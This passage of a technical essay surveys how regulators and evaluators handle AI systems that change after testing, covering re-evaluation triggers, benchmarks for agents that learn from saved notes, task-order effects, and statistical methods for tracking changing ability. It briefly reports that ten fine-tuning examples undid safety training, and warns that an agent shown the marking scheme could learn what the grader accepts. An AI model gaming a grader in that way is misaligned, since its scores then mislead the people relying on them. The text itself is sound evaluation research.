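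Providers can meet their duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and treats evaluation as continuing throughout a model's life. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, this means lighter tests at chosen points during development, a full assessment before release, and another before the provider updates its report to the regulator. The code also allows less work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, and METR (2025) includes a section on this category in a framework text based on the code. To qualify, a model must, among other things, score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. This criterion compares the model's behaviour with a fixed reference and checks for increases, which is the right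 change to look for in dangerous abilities. But a small benchmark can miss a real rise, so the provider should also have to show how large a rise must be for its tests to detect it.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a manufacturer to apply again if a software change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. A manufacturer can use a change control plan to get changes approved in advance. The FDA (2024) recommended that such a plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and their expected impact. The latest version of this guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write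 in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that changes covered by an approved plan need no new application, though others may.

For example, the maker of a program that looks for tumours on scans might plan to retrain it twice a year, and promise to release a new version only if that version finds at least 95% of the tumours in a reserved set of scans and does no worse on scans from any one type of machine. The device remains the same because it keeps its intended use (the specification criterion) and passes a check agreed beforehand (the behaviour criterion). Of all these rules, this one is closest to a proper equivalence test. It suits a device with one narrow job, but such a plan would be much harder to write for a general-purpose model, since nobody can list all its uses or all the ways retraining might affect them.

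California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used for later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial. Outsiders can hold each of these developers to its own criterion, but two developers may treat the same kind of update differently.

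Companies' frameworks have used both numerical thresholds and judgement. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever "effective compute" (the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled during training. The April 2025 version instead covered each new frontier model, updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability, and significant changes in how OpenAI made a model available, such as releasing its weights. That last condition comes close to treating the running system as the subject, because the weights may not have changed. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. The time limit was meant to catch small changes that add up without any one crossing a threshold.

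### Training compute as a trigger

The main argument for thresholds based on training compute is that a developer plans its computation in advance, so it can work out whether it will exceed them before testing anything. A threshold based on ability would require agreement on which abilities matter and how to measure them, and the Commission says a complete list is not feasible for general-purpose models. A high compute threshold also spares small companies. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability and that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold.

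A threshold set relative to the original training compute treats small and large models equally if their original training used the same amount of data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of training data. When a company trains the same model further, the number of weights stays the same, so the threshold is effectively a limit on additional data. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, further training reaches a one-third threshold at 5 trillion tokens.

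The same arithmetic shows that the rule can detect very little. If the repair company fine-tunes that model on 5,000 repairs of 4,000 tokens each, it uses 20 million tokens. It would need 250,000 times as much data to reach the threshold, yet a few thousand good examples might well change how the assistant does its job. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to undo safety training. Other changes use no training compute, such as the two settings that nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. Modifications can also accumulate. If four companies in turn each add 30% of the original compute, the last model has had more than twice the original training, but none of the companies has reached the threshold.

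Outsiders may not be able to check the figures either. In Costa's sample of 62 AI systems, 19 of the 27 closed ones had no public estimate of training compute, including every closed one from 2026. The Commission can request information that the public lacks. If a company modifies somebody else's model and can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the guidelines instead use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

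These objections are much stronger against using compute to decide whether a score carries over than against using it to decide who must file documents. A modification that uses a third of the original compute has probably changed the model enough to justify a full new test. One that uses a millionth may have changed it too, so an evaluator who wants to keep the old score still needs a paired comparison, with a margin chosen beforehand.

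## Testing a system that learns during the test

An evaluator can usually keep ports and updates out of her test, but learning is harder to keep out, because the test itself can cause it. Suppose an assistant saves a note after every job, and its chance of completing a job rises steadily from 60% on the first of 100 jobs to 80% on the last. It will complete about 70 jobs, although it had a 70% chance only around the middle of the test. A customer who rents the assistant as it was beforehand should expect 60 repairs, and one who rents it as it is afterwards should expect 80. (These numbers are invented, like all those for the repair company in this section.)

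*Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, by Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, separates the constant part of a system, A, which includes its identity, from its knowledge, K, which covers everything that learning can change. The system's performance on a task X is then P(X, A, K). In the example, A is the same for all 100 jobs and K is different for each one. We can therefore say that one subject took the whole test, which agrees with the lineage criterion, but any report of its score has to include which K the score applies to.

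Bieger and colleagues complain that most tests of AI measure performance at a single point in time. For a system that adapts, they also want to know how fast it learns, how much it retains, whether its knowledge transfers to other tasks, and how easily new learning interferes with old.

### Which systems learn in use

Many products built on language models learn by saving text, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's ChatGPT has saved notes about its users since 2024. Agents that do longer tasks may also save "skills", which are reusable instructions for one kind of task, or rewrite parts of their own scaffold.

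*EvoLink-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several such agents. Hermes, from the company Nous Research, can review finished work and edit its notes and skills. Prime Agent revises its scaffold, and Adaptive Auto-Harness changes its prompts, skills and notes. OpenCode, DeepSeek Harness and ZCode had no procedure for learning from a finished task in the configurations the researchers audited, though they could still use files left over from earlier work. An agent with a learning procedure may still not learn. In the audited records, Hermes's saved state never changed after a task.

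Other systems do change their weights. In 2022 engineers at ByteDance described Monolith, a recommendation system that trains on users' behaviour as it arrives and sends new weights to the copy in use within minutes. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said in 2025 that it retrained the model behind its editing suggestions on users' reactions and released new versions several times a day. An evaluator who tests such a product for a week tests many sets of weights, although her test contributes little to the changes.

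### Practice effects in people

People who test humans have long known that taking a test changes the person who takes it. In 2007 John Hausknecht and colleagues combined results from 107 samples, totaling more than 130,000 people who had taken a cognitive ability test more than once. Scores rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation on the second attempt, or roughly four IQ points. The rise was larger when people took the identical test again, and larger still when they had coaching in between.

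Psychologists handle learning from a test in two ways that carry over to AI. They write parallel versions of the test, so that people can't simply remember the answers. To find out whether a training course works, they also test a second group twice without giving it the course, then subtract that group's improvement from the trained group's. An agent may need both precautions more than a person does, since a saved note can preserve an answer word for word.

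### Freezing, resetting and letting the system run

An evaluator has three basic ways to test a system that learns:

| Design | What she does | Question it answers | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Lets the system read what it has saved but not save anything new | What can this snapshot do? | 60 before the jobs, 80 after them |
| Reset | Restores the starting snapshot before every item | What can this snapshot do with a new item, including anything it learns during that item? | 60 |
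| Free run | Lets the system learn, and records each result in order | How well does it do over this sequence of work? | 70, rising from 60% to 80% |

Freezing and resetting give the same result here, but they can differ on long tasks. An agent might try a repair, save a note about why it failed, and read the note before trying again. Freezing prevents this, while resetting allows it because the reset happens only after the task ends. Freezing also changes the program by disabling part of it, and the agent may waste time trying to save notes.

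Bieger and colleagues point out that an evaluator in a laboratory can reset the system whenever she likes. But she must also reset anything the system has changed outside itself. If the system leaves a half-finished script in a shared folder or posts a message on a test website, the next copy of the system may find it.

A reset erases everything the system learned from earlier items. This is appropriate if the claim is about the snapshot, but it makes a fast learner and a slow learner look alike. It also hides harm that builds up over time, such as an agent filling its memory with bad advice over a month. Resets make some tasks impossible, too. In one part of EvoLink-Bench, a user explains a rule once and later expects the agent to apply it without a reminder, which the agent can't do if the tester has wiped the rule from its memory.

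Chen and colleagues ran their agents under three conditions close to these designs. "Reset" wipes the workspace and the agent's state before each task. "Frozen" keeps both but disables the learning procedure, so files and conversations still accumulate. "Evolving" keeps everything and allows learning. OpenCode, running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, scored 45 out of 100 under Reset, 82 under Frozen and 87 under Evolving on tasks that depend on facts and rules. On tasks that depend on skill, such as programming and data analysis, it scored 57, 57 and 63. Most of the gain on the fact and rule tasks therefore came from keeping information, without the learning procedure.

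In their results, a higher score under Evolving does not necessarily mean that a system learned. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek Harness scored 7.7 points higher on the skill tasks under Evolving than under Frozen, even though it had no learning procedure. Adaptive Auto-Harness, which had one, gained only 1.2 points. The researchers had no repeated runs from which to estimate chance variation, and the software changed during the experiment.

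### Repeating the run and shuffling the tasks

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, measured how much such results depend on luck and on the order of the tasks. The researchers, at the software company Salesforce, tested two published methods that give an agent a memory:

- Agent Workflow Memory turns successful attempts into short sets of steps and shows the agent all of them on every later task.
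- ReasoningBank writes up to three lessons after each task, whether the agent succeeded or failed, and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task.

The researchers tested the agents on three benchmarks that involve operating websites. WebArena has 812 tasks in six groups, such as shopping sites and maps. VisualWebArena has 910 tasks in three groups and requires the agent to understand images. SCUBA, which uses customer-management software, had 267 usable tasks in three groups. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini did the tasks and wrote the memories. After each task, the researchers told it whether it had succeeded, so it did not have to judge its own work. They ran each experiment three times from the beginning and compared the results with those of an agent that had no memory.

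Even without a memory, the agent's scores varied between runs. On WebArena's 180 tasks about the programming site GitLab, its best run beat its worst by 4.4 percentage points. With ReasoningBank, a memory method, the gap grew to 7.8 points. Across two memory methods and 12 groups of tasks, the standard deviation between runs was larger with memory in 17 of 24 comparisons, and in 11 of those it was more than 50% larger.

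We would expect this if early luck compounds. An agent that happens to succeed at job 5 writes a different note from one that fails, and that note influences its later jobs, which produce further notes. But three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and both methods are compared with the same baseline. For one group of SCUBA tasks, the runs without memory were unusually alike, so both methods appear to have increased the variation more than fivefold. The pattern was weaker with other models. ReasoningBank increased the variation in 7 of 12 comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. There is therefore better evidence that runs differ a lot than that memory makes them differ more.

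Ye and colleagues next changed the order of the tasks. These are the average percentages of WebArena tasks that the agents completed:

| Agent | Default order | First shuffled order | Second shuffled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.8 | Not affected by order | Not affected by order |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

In the default order, ReasoningBank gained 1.5 points over the agent with no memory. The p-value was 0.23, so the gain could easily be due to chance. After three more runs of each agent, the gain was about the same size and the p-value fell to 0.07. In the shuffled orders, ReasoningBank lost an average of 4.5 points. A company that relied on one run in the default order might have bought a memory system that made its agent worse.

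The default order follows the tasks' identification numbers, but it turned out to run from easy to hard. On two of the sequences that the researchers plotted, the agent without a memory completed about 75% of the tasks at the start and fewer than 40% after task 150. The researchers suspect that the people who wrote the benchmark began with simple tasks and moved on to harder ones. An agent that follows this order has probably filled its memory with lessons from tasks it got right by the time it reaches the ones it often fails.

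The hidden order can also mislead an evaluator who plots success against time. Even if the agent learned nothing, its success rate would fall from 75% to 40%, which would look like forgetting. To see the effect of learning, she has to compare the agent, job by job, with one that doesn't learn.

The effect of shuffling varied by benchmark. On VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank scored 55.6% in the default order and slightly higher in both shuffled orders, while Agent Workflow Memory lost about two points. The researchers did not shuffle SCUBA. On WebArena, ReasoningBank did worse after shuffling with all three models, but by different amounts. With GPT-OSS-120B, it fell from level with the no-memory agent to 3.6 points below it, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from two points above to about one below.

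### Wrong lessons

Ye and colleagues read some of the notes to find out how a memory could make an agent worse. Many gave advice that would have been sensible in a different situation. The agents could use only a web browser, but the model that wrote the notes lacked this information and kept recommending programming interfaces. It also advised the agent to ask the user for confirmation even though there was no user to answer, so the agent could wait until its time ran out.

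The agent drew stranger lessons from ambiguous tasks. One user of a shopping site asked to see something for a jaw problem, and the agent gave medical advice when it should have found a mouth guard in the shop. After learning that it had failed, it saved a note about gathering details of a patient's symptoms before giving medical guidance. In another task the correct answer was zero, but the marking program rejected "$0.00" because it required "0". The agent concluded that it should have searched the customer's other accounts.

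A lucky success could be just as harmful. When a map website failed to load, one agent estimated a driving time from the straight-line distance between two points. The answer was right, so the agent saved the method and kept using it instead of the map's route finder. The earlier the agent saved the method, the more often it relied on it in later tasks, which may help explain why runs of the same experiment diverged.

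The researchers then told the memory-writing model how the benchmark had marked each task, which clicks had failed, and which kinds of advice to avoid. With all three additions, ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second. They calculated that this recovered 31% of the loss. The agent still did worse than one with no memory, and they don't know what accounts for the rest of the loss.

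If an evaluator shows a system the marking scheme after each task, the system may learn what the marking program accepts, such as "0" instead of "$0.00". This would raise its score without making it more useful. The evaluator should therefore measure the final result on tasks with a different marking scheme, or check a sample by hand.

### When the order decides which method wins

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, found an even larger effect of order in a simulated financial market. Their benchmark, EvoPathBench, lets an agent trade for a few short episodes and save what it learns after each. In one experiment, three methods learned from the same five kinds of episode in three different orders, with the same random seeds. The table gives each method's final advantage over an agent that did not learn, on the benchmark's own scale:

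| Method | Original order | Reversed | Another fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Memory | +0.5 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| SkillOpt | +5.6 | −3.9 | +0.9 |
| SkillBoost | −0.2 | +5.9 | +0.6 |

A different method performs best in each order. SkillOpt and SkillBoost both keep a document of trading advice and test proposed changes before accepting them. Consolidated Memory waits until two episodes support the same rule, which may be why its results vary less.

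The experiment was small, with ten chances to revise the document in each order, and luck during learning may explain some of the differences. Lin and colleagues tested a single saved version of SkillBoost 50 times on each of two episodes, and the standard deviation of its advantage was 0.9 on one and 0.5 on the other. Randomness in the final test is therefore unlikely to explain SkillOpt's swing of more than nine points, but it could easily explain the small gaps in the last column.

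No single task order always helps, so evaluators can't apply one standard correction for it. Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, found the opposite of what the WebArena results might suggest. They compared easy-to-hard with hard-to-easy sequences in two simulated environments, one with household chores and one with science experiments. All three of their memory methods did better on average when the hard tasks came first. ReMem, which edits its memory as it works, completed 81% of the tasks with the hard ones first and 77% with the easy ones first. For ExpRAG, which looks up similar past tasks, the figures were 69% and 57%. The researchers suggest that lessons from hard tasks transfer better.

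The two findings don't strictly conflict, since a random order differs from a hard-to-easy one, and the tasks and methods also differed. But together they mean that an evaluator can't predict which order will raise a system's score and has to try several.

### How benchmarks arrange their tasks

Some benchmarks order their tasks to test a particular question about learning. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of five tasks. In one kind, the agent does the same task three times and then two variants with different details, such as another file name or search term. Improvement on the repeats alone suggests that the agent memorised a solution, while improvement on the variants suggests that it learned a method. In another, three unrelated tasks come between the first attempt and a repeat or variant, to check whether the agent forgets. Agents start with either an empty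 memory or one containing 20 irrelevant skills, which make the useful ones harder to find.

SEA-Eval records the number of tokens as well as the success rate. An agent that already completes nearly every task can't improve its success rate much, but it may learn to do the work with fewer tokens. GenericAgent succeeded on 95% of the easy tasks. Its average use fell from 199,000 tokens on the first attempt to 64,000 on the third, then rose to 96,000 on the first variant and 140,000 on the second. It seems to have kept only part of what it gained, though the second variant may also have needed more work, since four of the five agents used more tokens on it than on the first. Because the second variant always came last, the experiment can't separate its difficulty from the effect of learning. Swapping the order of the variants in half of the sequences would separate them.

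Evo-Memory turns existing datasets into a stream of tasks. After each task, the agent finds out whether it succeeded and may update its memory. This lets evaluators reuse ten familiar datasets, including exam questions and simulated household chores. But the tasks in a dataset may be far more alike than a user's requests. Wei and colleagues found that ReMem improved more on datasets whose tasks were more alike, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.56 for another. A high score for learning on a uniform dataset may therefore overstate how much the same agent would learn from a month of varied work.

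EvoLink-Bench controls how long an agent has to remember something. A typical skill sequence has 15 tasks, five for each of three skills. The last task for each skill is a "probe", a new task that shows whether earlier practice helped. In "blocked" sequences, all five tasks for a skill come together. In "interleaved" sequences, tasks for the three skills alternate, so two other tasks separate each probe from the last practice task for that skill. "Delayed" sequences put the probes at the end, after gaps of up to ten tasks.

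Reporting the probes separately can change the conclusion. For Adaptive Auto-Harness with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Evolving scored 1.2 points higher than Frozen across all 144 skill tasks but 13.3 points higher on the 30 probes. The average over all tasks includes the early ones, when the agent had little to remember. However, 30 probes is a small sample, and without repeated runs Chen and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference was due to chance.

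### Alternating learning with frozen tests

An older approach combines two of the basic designs by pausing the learning at intervals to run a test. The Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2017, alternated learning blocks with evaluation blocks. A system trained on a stream of tasks in the learning blocks and worked on test tasks in the evaluation blocks without learning from them. Repeating the same test tasks in every evaluation block let researchers see a skill appear, improve or fade.

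EvoPathBench applies the same idea to agents that save text. It tests each agent before the first learning episode and after each of the five that follow. Each time, it makes a read-only copy of the agent's saved state and tests the copy on new episodes. The original goes on to its next learning episode without taking the test, so it can't learn anything from the test.

The benchmark has three kinds of sequence. In the first, all five episodes teach the same thing, and the final test includes both familiar and altered conditions. In the second, two episodes on one subject come before three on others, to see whether the agent keeps what it learned first. In the third, the rule the agent learned reverses after three episodes, and the tests measure how quickly it adapts.

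Lin and colleagues make two comparisons at each stop. One subtracts the score of an agent that goes through the same sequence without saving anything. The other subtracts the agent's own score with its saved state hidden. If Y is the score, then

gain from learning = Y(learning agent) − Y(agent that saves nothing)

effect of the saved state = Y(learning agent) − Y(same agent, saved state hidden)

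averaged over the test episodes. The first shows whether the whole procedure helped, and the second whether the agent's advantage depends on what it saved.

The agent that saves nothing was an important control. On the sequences that test for forgetting, it scored lower on the second test than on the first in 23.6% of cases, although it had nothing to forget. SkillOpt scored lower in 20.8% of cases, so the frequency of its drops doesn't show that it forgets. Its weakness was the size of its losses, which averaged 5.6 when they occurred, compared with 3.1 for the control.

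SkillOpt gained 0.76 under familiar conditions but lost 0.27 under altered ones, so a test with only familiar episodes would have overstated its performance. On the sequences with a reversed rule, no method adapted reliably better than the control after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

### A protocol

Suppose the repair company wants to claim that its assistant gets better with experience. It starts from a snapshot with no notes and sets aside two groups of jobs. The assistant practises on 200 of them. The other 100 form a held-out test, half of it in programming languages that appear in the practice jobs and half in languages that don't. The company could then do the following:

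| Part of the test | What happens | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning runs | Eight copies of the assistant do the practice jobs and save notes, two copies in each of four orders | 1,600 |
| Tests of the learning copies | A read-only snapshot of each takes the held-out test after 100 and 200 practice jobs | 1,600 |
| Control practice | The assistant does the practice jobs three times without saving notes | 600 |
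| Control tests | The assistant takes the held-out test eight times at the start, middle and end, without notes | 2,400 |
| Tests with notes hidden | The eight final snapshots take the held-out test again without access to their notes | 800 |

That makes 7,000 jobs, which cost $21,700 at the rate of $310 per 100 jobs in the company's earlier record. A company that can't afford this could drop the midpoint tests before reducing the number of learning runs.

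The control's practice results show how hard each job is for an assistant without notes. Since the control carries nothing from one job to the next, the company can rearrange these results to match any of the four orders and doesn't need a separate control for each. The company should run the control's held-out tests on the same days as the learning copies'. Then, if the provider changes the model halfway through, both scores will move, and the company won't mistake the change for learning.

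At least one order should resemble how work arrives in practice, for example by following the dates of past requests. The others can be random. The company can separate the effect of order from luck by running two copies in each order. If copies given the same order differ as much as copies given different orders, there is no sign that order matters.

It is tempting to save money by letting one copy learn and then testing it many times, but this measures only that copy. Let L be the standard deviation that comes from differences in learning, T the standard deviation that comes from chance in a single test, R the number of learning runs and k the number of tests of each final snapshot. The standard error of the average score is then

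√(L²/R + T²/(R × k))

If L is 4 points and T is 3, testing one learning run nine times gives a standard error of 4.1 points, while testing nine runs once each gives 1.7. More tests of the same snapshot cannot bring the error below 4 points. With the company's eight runs and eight control tests, the standard error of the final difference is about 2.1 points, so the company could easily attribute a gain of less than 4 points to luck. These errors cover only variation on these 100 held-out jobs, and a claim about repairs in general would need a larger set.

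Hiding the notes tests whether they are the only thing the assistant carries forward. If they are, its score should return to the control's. If it doesn't, something else has changed, perhaps a script the assistant wrote for itself or a setting it altered. The company should also check whether the saved state changed at all during learning, since an agent like Hermes may have a learning procedure but never save anything with it.

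During the held-out tests, the company restores each snapshot before every job, so that the assistant can't use what it learned on one test job in the next. The company keeps the starting state, all 16 later snapshots, the order of the jobs, the results and the model version. Another evaluator can then test the same snapshots on new questions a year later, as long as the model is still available. Repeating the practice jobs would not recreate a lost snapshot, because the assistant would probably write different notes.

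The company's promises should depend on what its customers receive. If they all rent the same finished snapshot, the company can choose one of the eight, but it should measure that snapshot again on new jobs, since the best of eight scores is probably partly luck. If each customer gets a fresh assistant that learns on its own, each gets a single run, with the work in whatever order it arrives. Suppose the control completes 68 of the held-out jobs and the eight trained copies average 76, but one of them completes only 63. The average gain would be real, but a customer with an assistant like that one would be better off deleting its notes. The company should therefore publish all eight scores, and may need to offer customers a way to restore an earlier state.

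## Estimating an ability that is still changing

Testing a learning agent produces a series of results, which the evaluator usually has to reduce to one or two numbers. Suppose an agent's chance of completing a task rises steadily from 40% on the first of 100 tasks to 70% on the last. (Figures in this section without a named source are invented.) The agent will complete about 55 tasks, and so will an agent that stays at 55% throughout or one that declines steadily from 70% to 40%.

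A fluid ability is one that may change during measurement. The term is unrelated to "fluid intelligence", which is what psychologists call the capacity to reason about unfamiliar problems.

### Choosing what to report

For the agent that rises from 40% to 70%, an evaluator could report any of these:

| Number | Value | Decision it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Level at a stated time | 46% at task 20 | Whether the agent is ready for work that starts then |
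| Final level | 70% | Whether to rent the trained snapshot |
| Area under the learning curve | 0.55 | Whether to use the agent while it is still learning |
| Speed of learning | Reaches 50% at task 34 | How much practice to pay for |
| Potential ability | Unknown from one run | Whether to invest in an agent that isn't good enough yet |

A learning curve plots the score against the amount of practice. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EvoTest*, use the area under it to compare agents that play text adventure games, in which the player types commands such as "go west". An agent plays the same game several times, always from the same starting position, and may revise its instructions, memory and settings between attempts. If R(e) is its score on attempt e, K the number of attempts and R_max the highest possible score, then

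area = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(K)] / (K × R_max)

On the game *Detective*, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the player, an agent that never learned had an area of 0.21. An agent using the researchers' method, in which a second model reads the record of each attempt and rewrites the player's configuration, had an area of 0.94.

The area is a good measure for a customer who needs useful work from the first day, because early failures count as much as late ones. But it depends on session length, so areas from sessions of different lengths aren't comparable. For example, an agent that scores 0.2 on its first five attempts and 0.9 on every later one has an area of 0.55 after ten attempts and 0.83 after fifty.

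Different curves can also have the same area, so someone deciding when to take a snapshot needs to see the curve itself. The full method of He and colleagues can return to an older, reliable configuration when a new one performs poorly. When they removed the rule that does this, the area on *Detective* fell to 0.68. Slow, smooth improvement could have produced the same figure, but the curve showed sudden collapses after the agent committed to a configuration that had succeeded once by luck.

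The measured speed of improvement depends on how gains and practice are counted. A rise from 60% to 75% is a gain of 15 points and removes three-eighths of the failures, while a rise from 90% to 95% gains only 5 points but removes half of them. The method from He and colleagues takes 20 to 30 seconds to revise the agent after each attempt, while the methods that retrain the weights took 5 to 10 minutes on four powerful processors. Two methods that improve equally fast per attempt could therefore differ greatly in how fast they improve per hour or per dollar.

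It can also be unclear which model a measured learning speed belongs to. Averaged over six games, He and colleagues' method had an area of 0.47, against 0.30 for GRPO, a method that adjusts the weights after each attempt. However, their method used Gemini, while GRPO was training Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. When Qwen played for both methods and also did the rewriting, the areas over three games were 0.35 for their method and 0.31 for GRPO, so most of the original lead may have come from the difference in models. With OpenAI's o3 doing the rewriting and Qwen still playing, their method's area rose to 0.40. That figure measures how fast the two models learn together, so a customer who gets only the player won't see the same speed.

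Averaging several copies can hide how each one learns. In 2004 the psychologist Charles Gallistel and two colleagues found that the smooth learning curve often resulted from averaging across a group of animals. Individual animals tended to improve abruptly, at different times. If eight copies of an assistant each jump from 40% to 70% at different times, their average score will rise gradually, passing through values that no copy ever scored.

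### A simple model of a moving ability

The levels in the table are true chances of success, which the evaluator can't see. If she estimates the final level from the last 10 tasks, her standard error is about 15 percentage points. Using the last 50 tasks reduces it to about 7, but the agent's average chance over those tasks was only 63%, so the estimate will tend to be 7 points too low.

She can do better by using all the results and giving more weight to recent ones. How much more depends on how fast the ability moves and how noisy the scores are. Anderson (2021), in *Measuring Changes in Ability with State Space Models*, describes the simplest model of this, with baseball as his example. Analysts there want to know a hitter's power, which changes over time, from home runs and other data that arrive at irregular intervals. The model has two parts:

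ability now = ability last time + random step

score now = ability now + noise

It is a state-space model, meaning that it separates a hidden state (the ability) from what people observe (the scores). Suppose the evaluator's current estimate is 50, with a variance of 25, which means a typical error of 5 points. The random step has a variance of 11. The agent then scores 60 on a new test whose noise has a variance of 36, roughly what a test of 70 tasks would give. She updates her estimate as follows:

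1. Add the variance of the step to the old variance: 25 + 11 = 36. The estimate itself stays at 50, since the step could go either way.
2. Work out the weight of the new score: 36 / (36 + 36) = 0.5.
3. Move the estimate by that share of the surprise: 50 + 0.5 × (60 − 50) = 55.
4. Reduce the variance by the same share: (1 − 0.5) × 36 = 18.

If she assumed that the ability could not change, the weight would be 25 / (25 + 36), or 0.41, and the estimate would be about 54.1, with a variance of 14.8. This estimate differs from the other by less than a point, but its variance is too small if the agent is learning.

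The gap widens as scores accumulate. If the ability is assumed to be fixed, the estimate is an average of all the scores, and the weight on the newest one falls to 9% by the tenth new score. If the ability can change, that weight settles at 42%, because each step adds as much uncertainty as each score removes. Suppose an agent scores 50 on each of 20 tests, then improves and scores 70 on each of the next five. The average of all 25 scores is 54, while the estimate that allows for change is 69.

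The evaluator can test one snapshot twice to find out how much of the variation is noise. With these figures, the difference between two scores of the same snapshot has a variance of 72, and the difference between scores before and after a step has a variance of 83. The step therefore accounts for a variance of 11. Because 72 and 83 are so close, she would need hundreds of pairs of scores to estimate the gap between them well.

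The model can also be wrong about the kind of change. Its steps are equally likely to go up or down, but a learning agent's ability may mostly go up. If the ability rises by 3 points from each test to the next, the estimate will settle about 4 points too low. Adding the expected gain to each step corrects this, as long as the gain continues. Models with a fixed step variance also don't allow for sudden changes, as Glickman (2001) points out in *Dynamic paired comparison models with stochastic variances*. Glickman, a statistician who works on chess ratings, mentions human cognitive development as a case where this matters. An agent that writes itself a useful script may change just as suddenly.

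For a snapshot that can't save anything, the step variance should be zero, and the update becomes an ordinary average. Freezing a system therefore makes its ability easier to measure as well as easier to describe. For a system that learns only from work, the steps should follow the number of tasks and not the calendar. (If a provider may replace the model behind an endpoint, calendar time matters again.)

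### Chess ratings and school tests

Chess organisations have long had to rate players who improve, decline or stop playing for years. The Elo system adjusts a player's rating after each game in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected results. *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) criticises Elo for treating all ratings as equally precise. Someone who has played 500 games this year could have the same rating as someone who last played in 1998, but the first player's rating is a much more precise estimate of current ability.

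Glickman's own system, Glicko, gives each player a rating deviation (RD) as well as a rating. The RD is the standard deviation of the estimate. It shrinks when the player plays and grows with time, as *glicko boost*, the description of a later version, explains:

new RD = √(RD² + c²)

The original system capped the result at 350, the RD of a newcomer. This calculation is the first step of the update above, since an RD of 5 and a c² of 11 give a new RD of 6. The organisers can choose c by deciding how long an old rating should take to become worthless. If a player with an RD of 50 should be as uncertain as a newcomer after 100 rating periods without a game, c is about 35. The later version instead estimates how fast RD grows from past results, and can raise a player's RD after an exceptional performance. An evaluator could copy this by trusting old scores less when a new one is far outside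 the expected range.

These methods work forwards, so an estimate for March uses only results up to March, which is right for a forecast. To find out afterwards when an agent improved, it is better to use later results too. Coulom's Whole-History Rating does this by fitting every player's whole record at once. In his experiments, it made better predictions than Elo and Glicko but took more computation.

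Schools also need to measure abilities that change, and some of the same mathematics works for them. *Dynamic Parameter Estimation in Student Monitoring Systems* (Brinkhuis and Maris, 2009) proposed using Elo to follow pupils' progress. Each answer counts as a game between the pupil and the question. A correct answer raises the pupil's rating and lowers the question's, so the system estimates ability and difficulty together. It needs no theory of how children's abilities grow, and it works even when pupils take different numbers of tests at different times. *Urnings* (Maris, Bolsinova and colleagues, 2020) introduced another rating system for tracking changing abilities, whose uses include online learning.

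Knowledge tracing, which computer tutors have used since the 1990s, treats a skill as something that a pupil either has or lacks. Suppose the tutor thinks there is a 50% chance that a pupil can add fractions. Pupils with the skill slip up 10% of the time, and pupils without it guess correctly 20% of the time. After a correct answer, the chance that she has the skill is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 82%

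If a pupil without the skill has a 10% chance of learning it from each exercise, the probability that the pupil has the skill by the next exercise is 84% after a right answer and 20% after a wrong one. The basic version of the model assumes that pupils never forget, which is a poor assumption for an agent that may overwrite its notes. It also treats a skill as either present or absent, which fits some agents well because a missing instruction can make every job of one kind fail until the agent writes it down.

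### Growth, easier tasks and luck

None of these methods can tell from one series of new tasks whether the agent improved or the tasks got easier. A common model of test results makes the chance of success depend only on the difference between ability a and difficulty d:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

Under this model, a success rate that rises from 40% to 70% means that a − d rose by about 1.25. The ability could have risen by that amount, the difficulty could have fallen by that amount, or each could have changed by part of it. These explanations all predict the same results, so collecting more results of the same kind doesn't help tell them apart.

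Anchor items, which are tasks whose difficulty the evaluator knows, can help. She usually knows it because she has given them to a subject that doesn't change, such as a frozen copy of the agent. If the frozen copy does the same 100 tasks and its success rate rises from 40% to 55%, the tasks became easier by about 0.61 logits, and learning accounts for the remaining 0.65 or so. Repeating some old tasks also works if she resets the learning agent after each one.

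A rating system that estimates ability and difficulty together measures a change in one test-taker against the others, so it fails if they all change at once. Suppose 50 agents run on one provider's model and the provider improves it. All of them will start to succeed more often, and the system will raise the agents' ratings but also lower the tasks' ratings, as if some of the improvement came from easier tasks.

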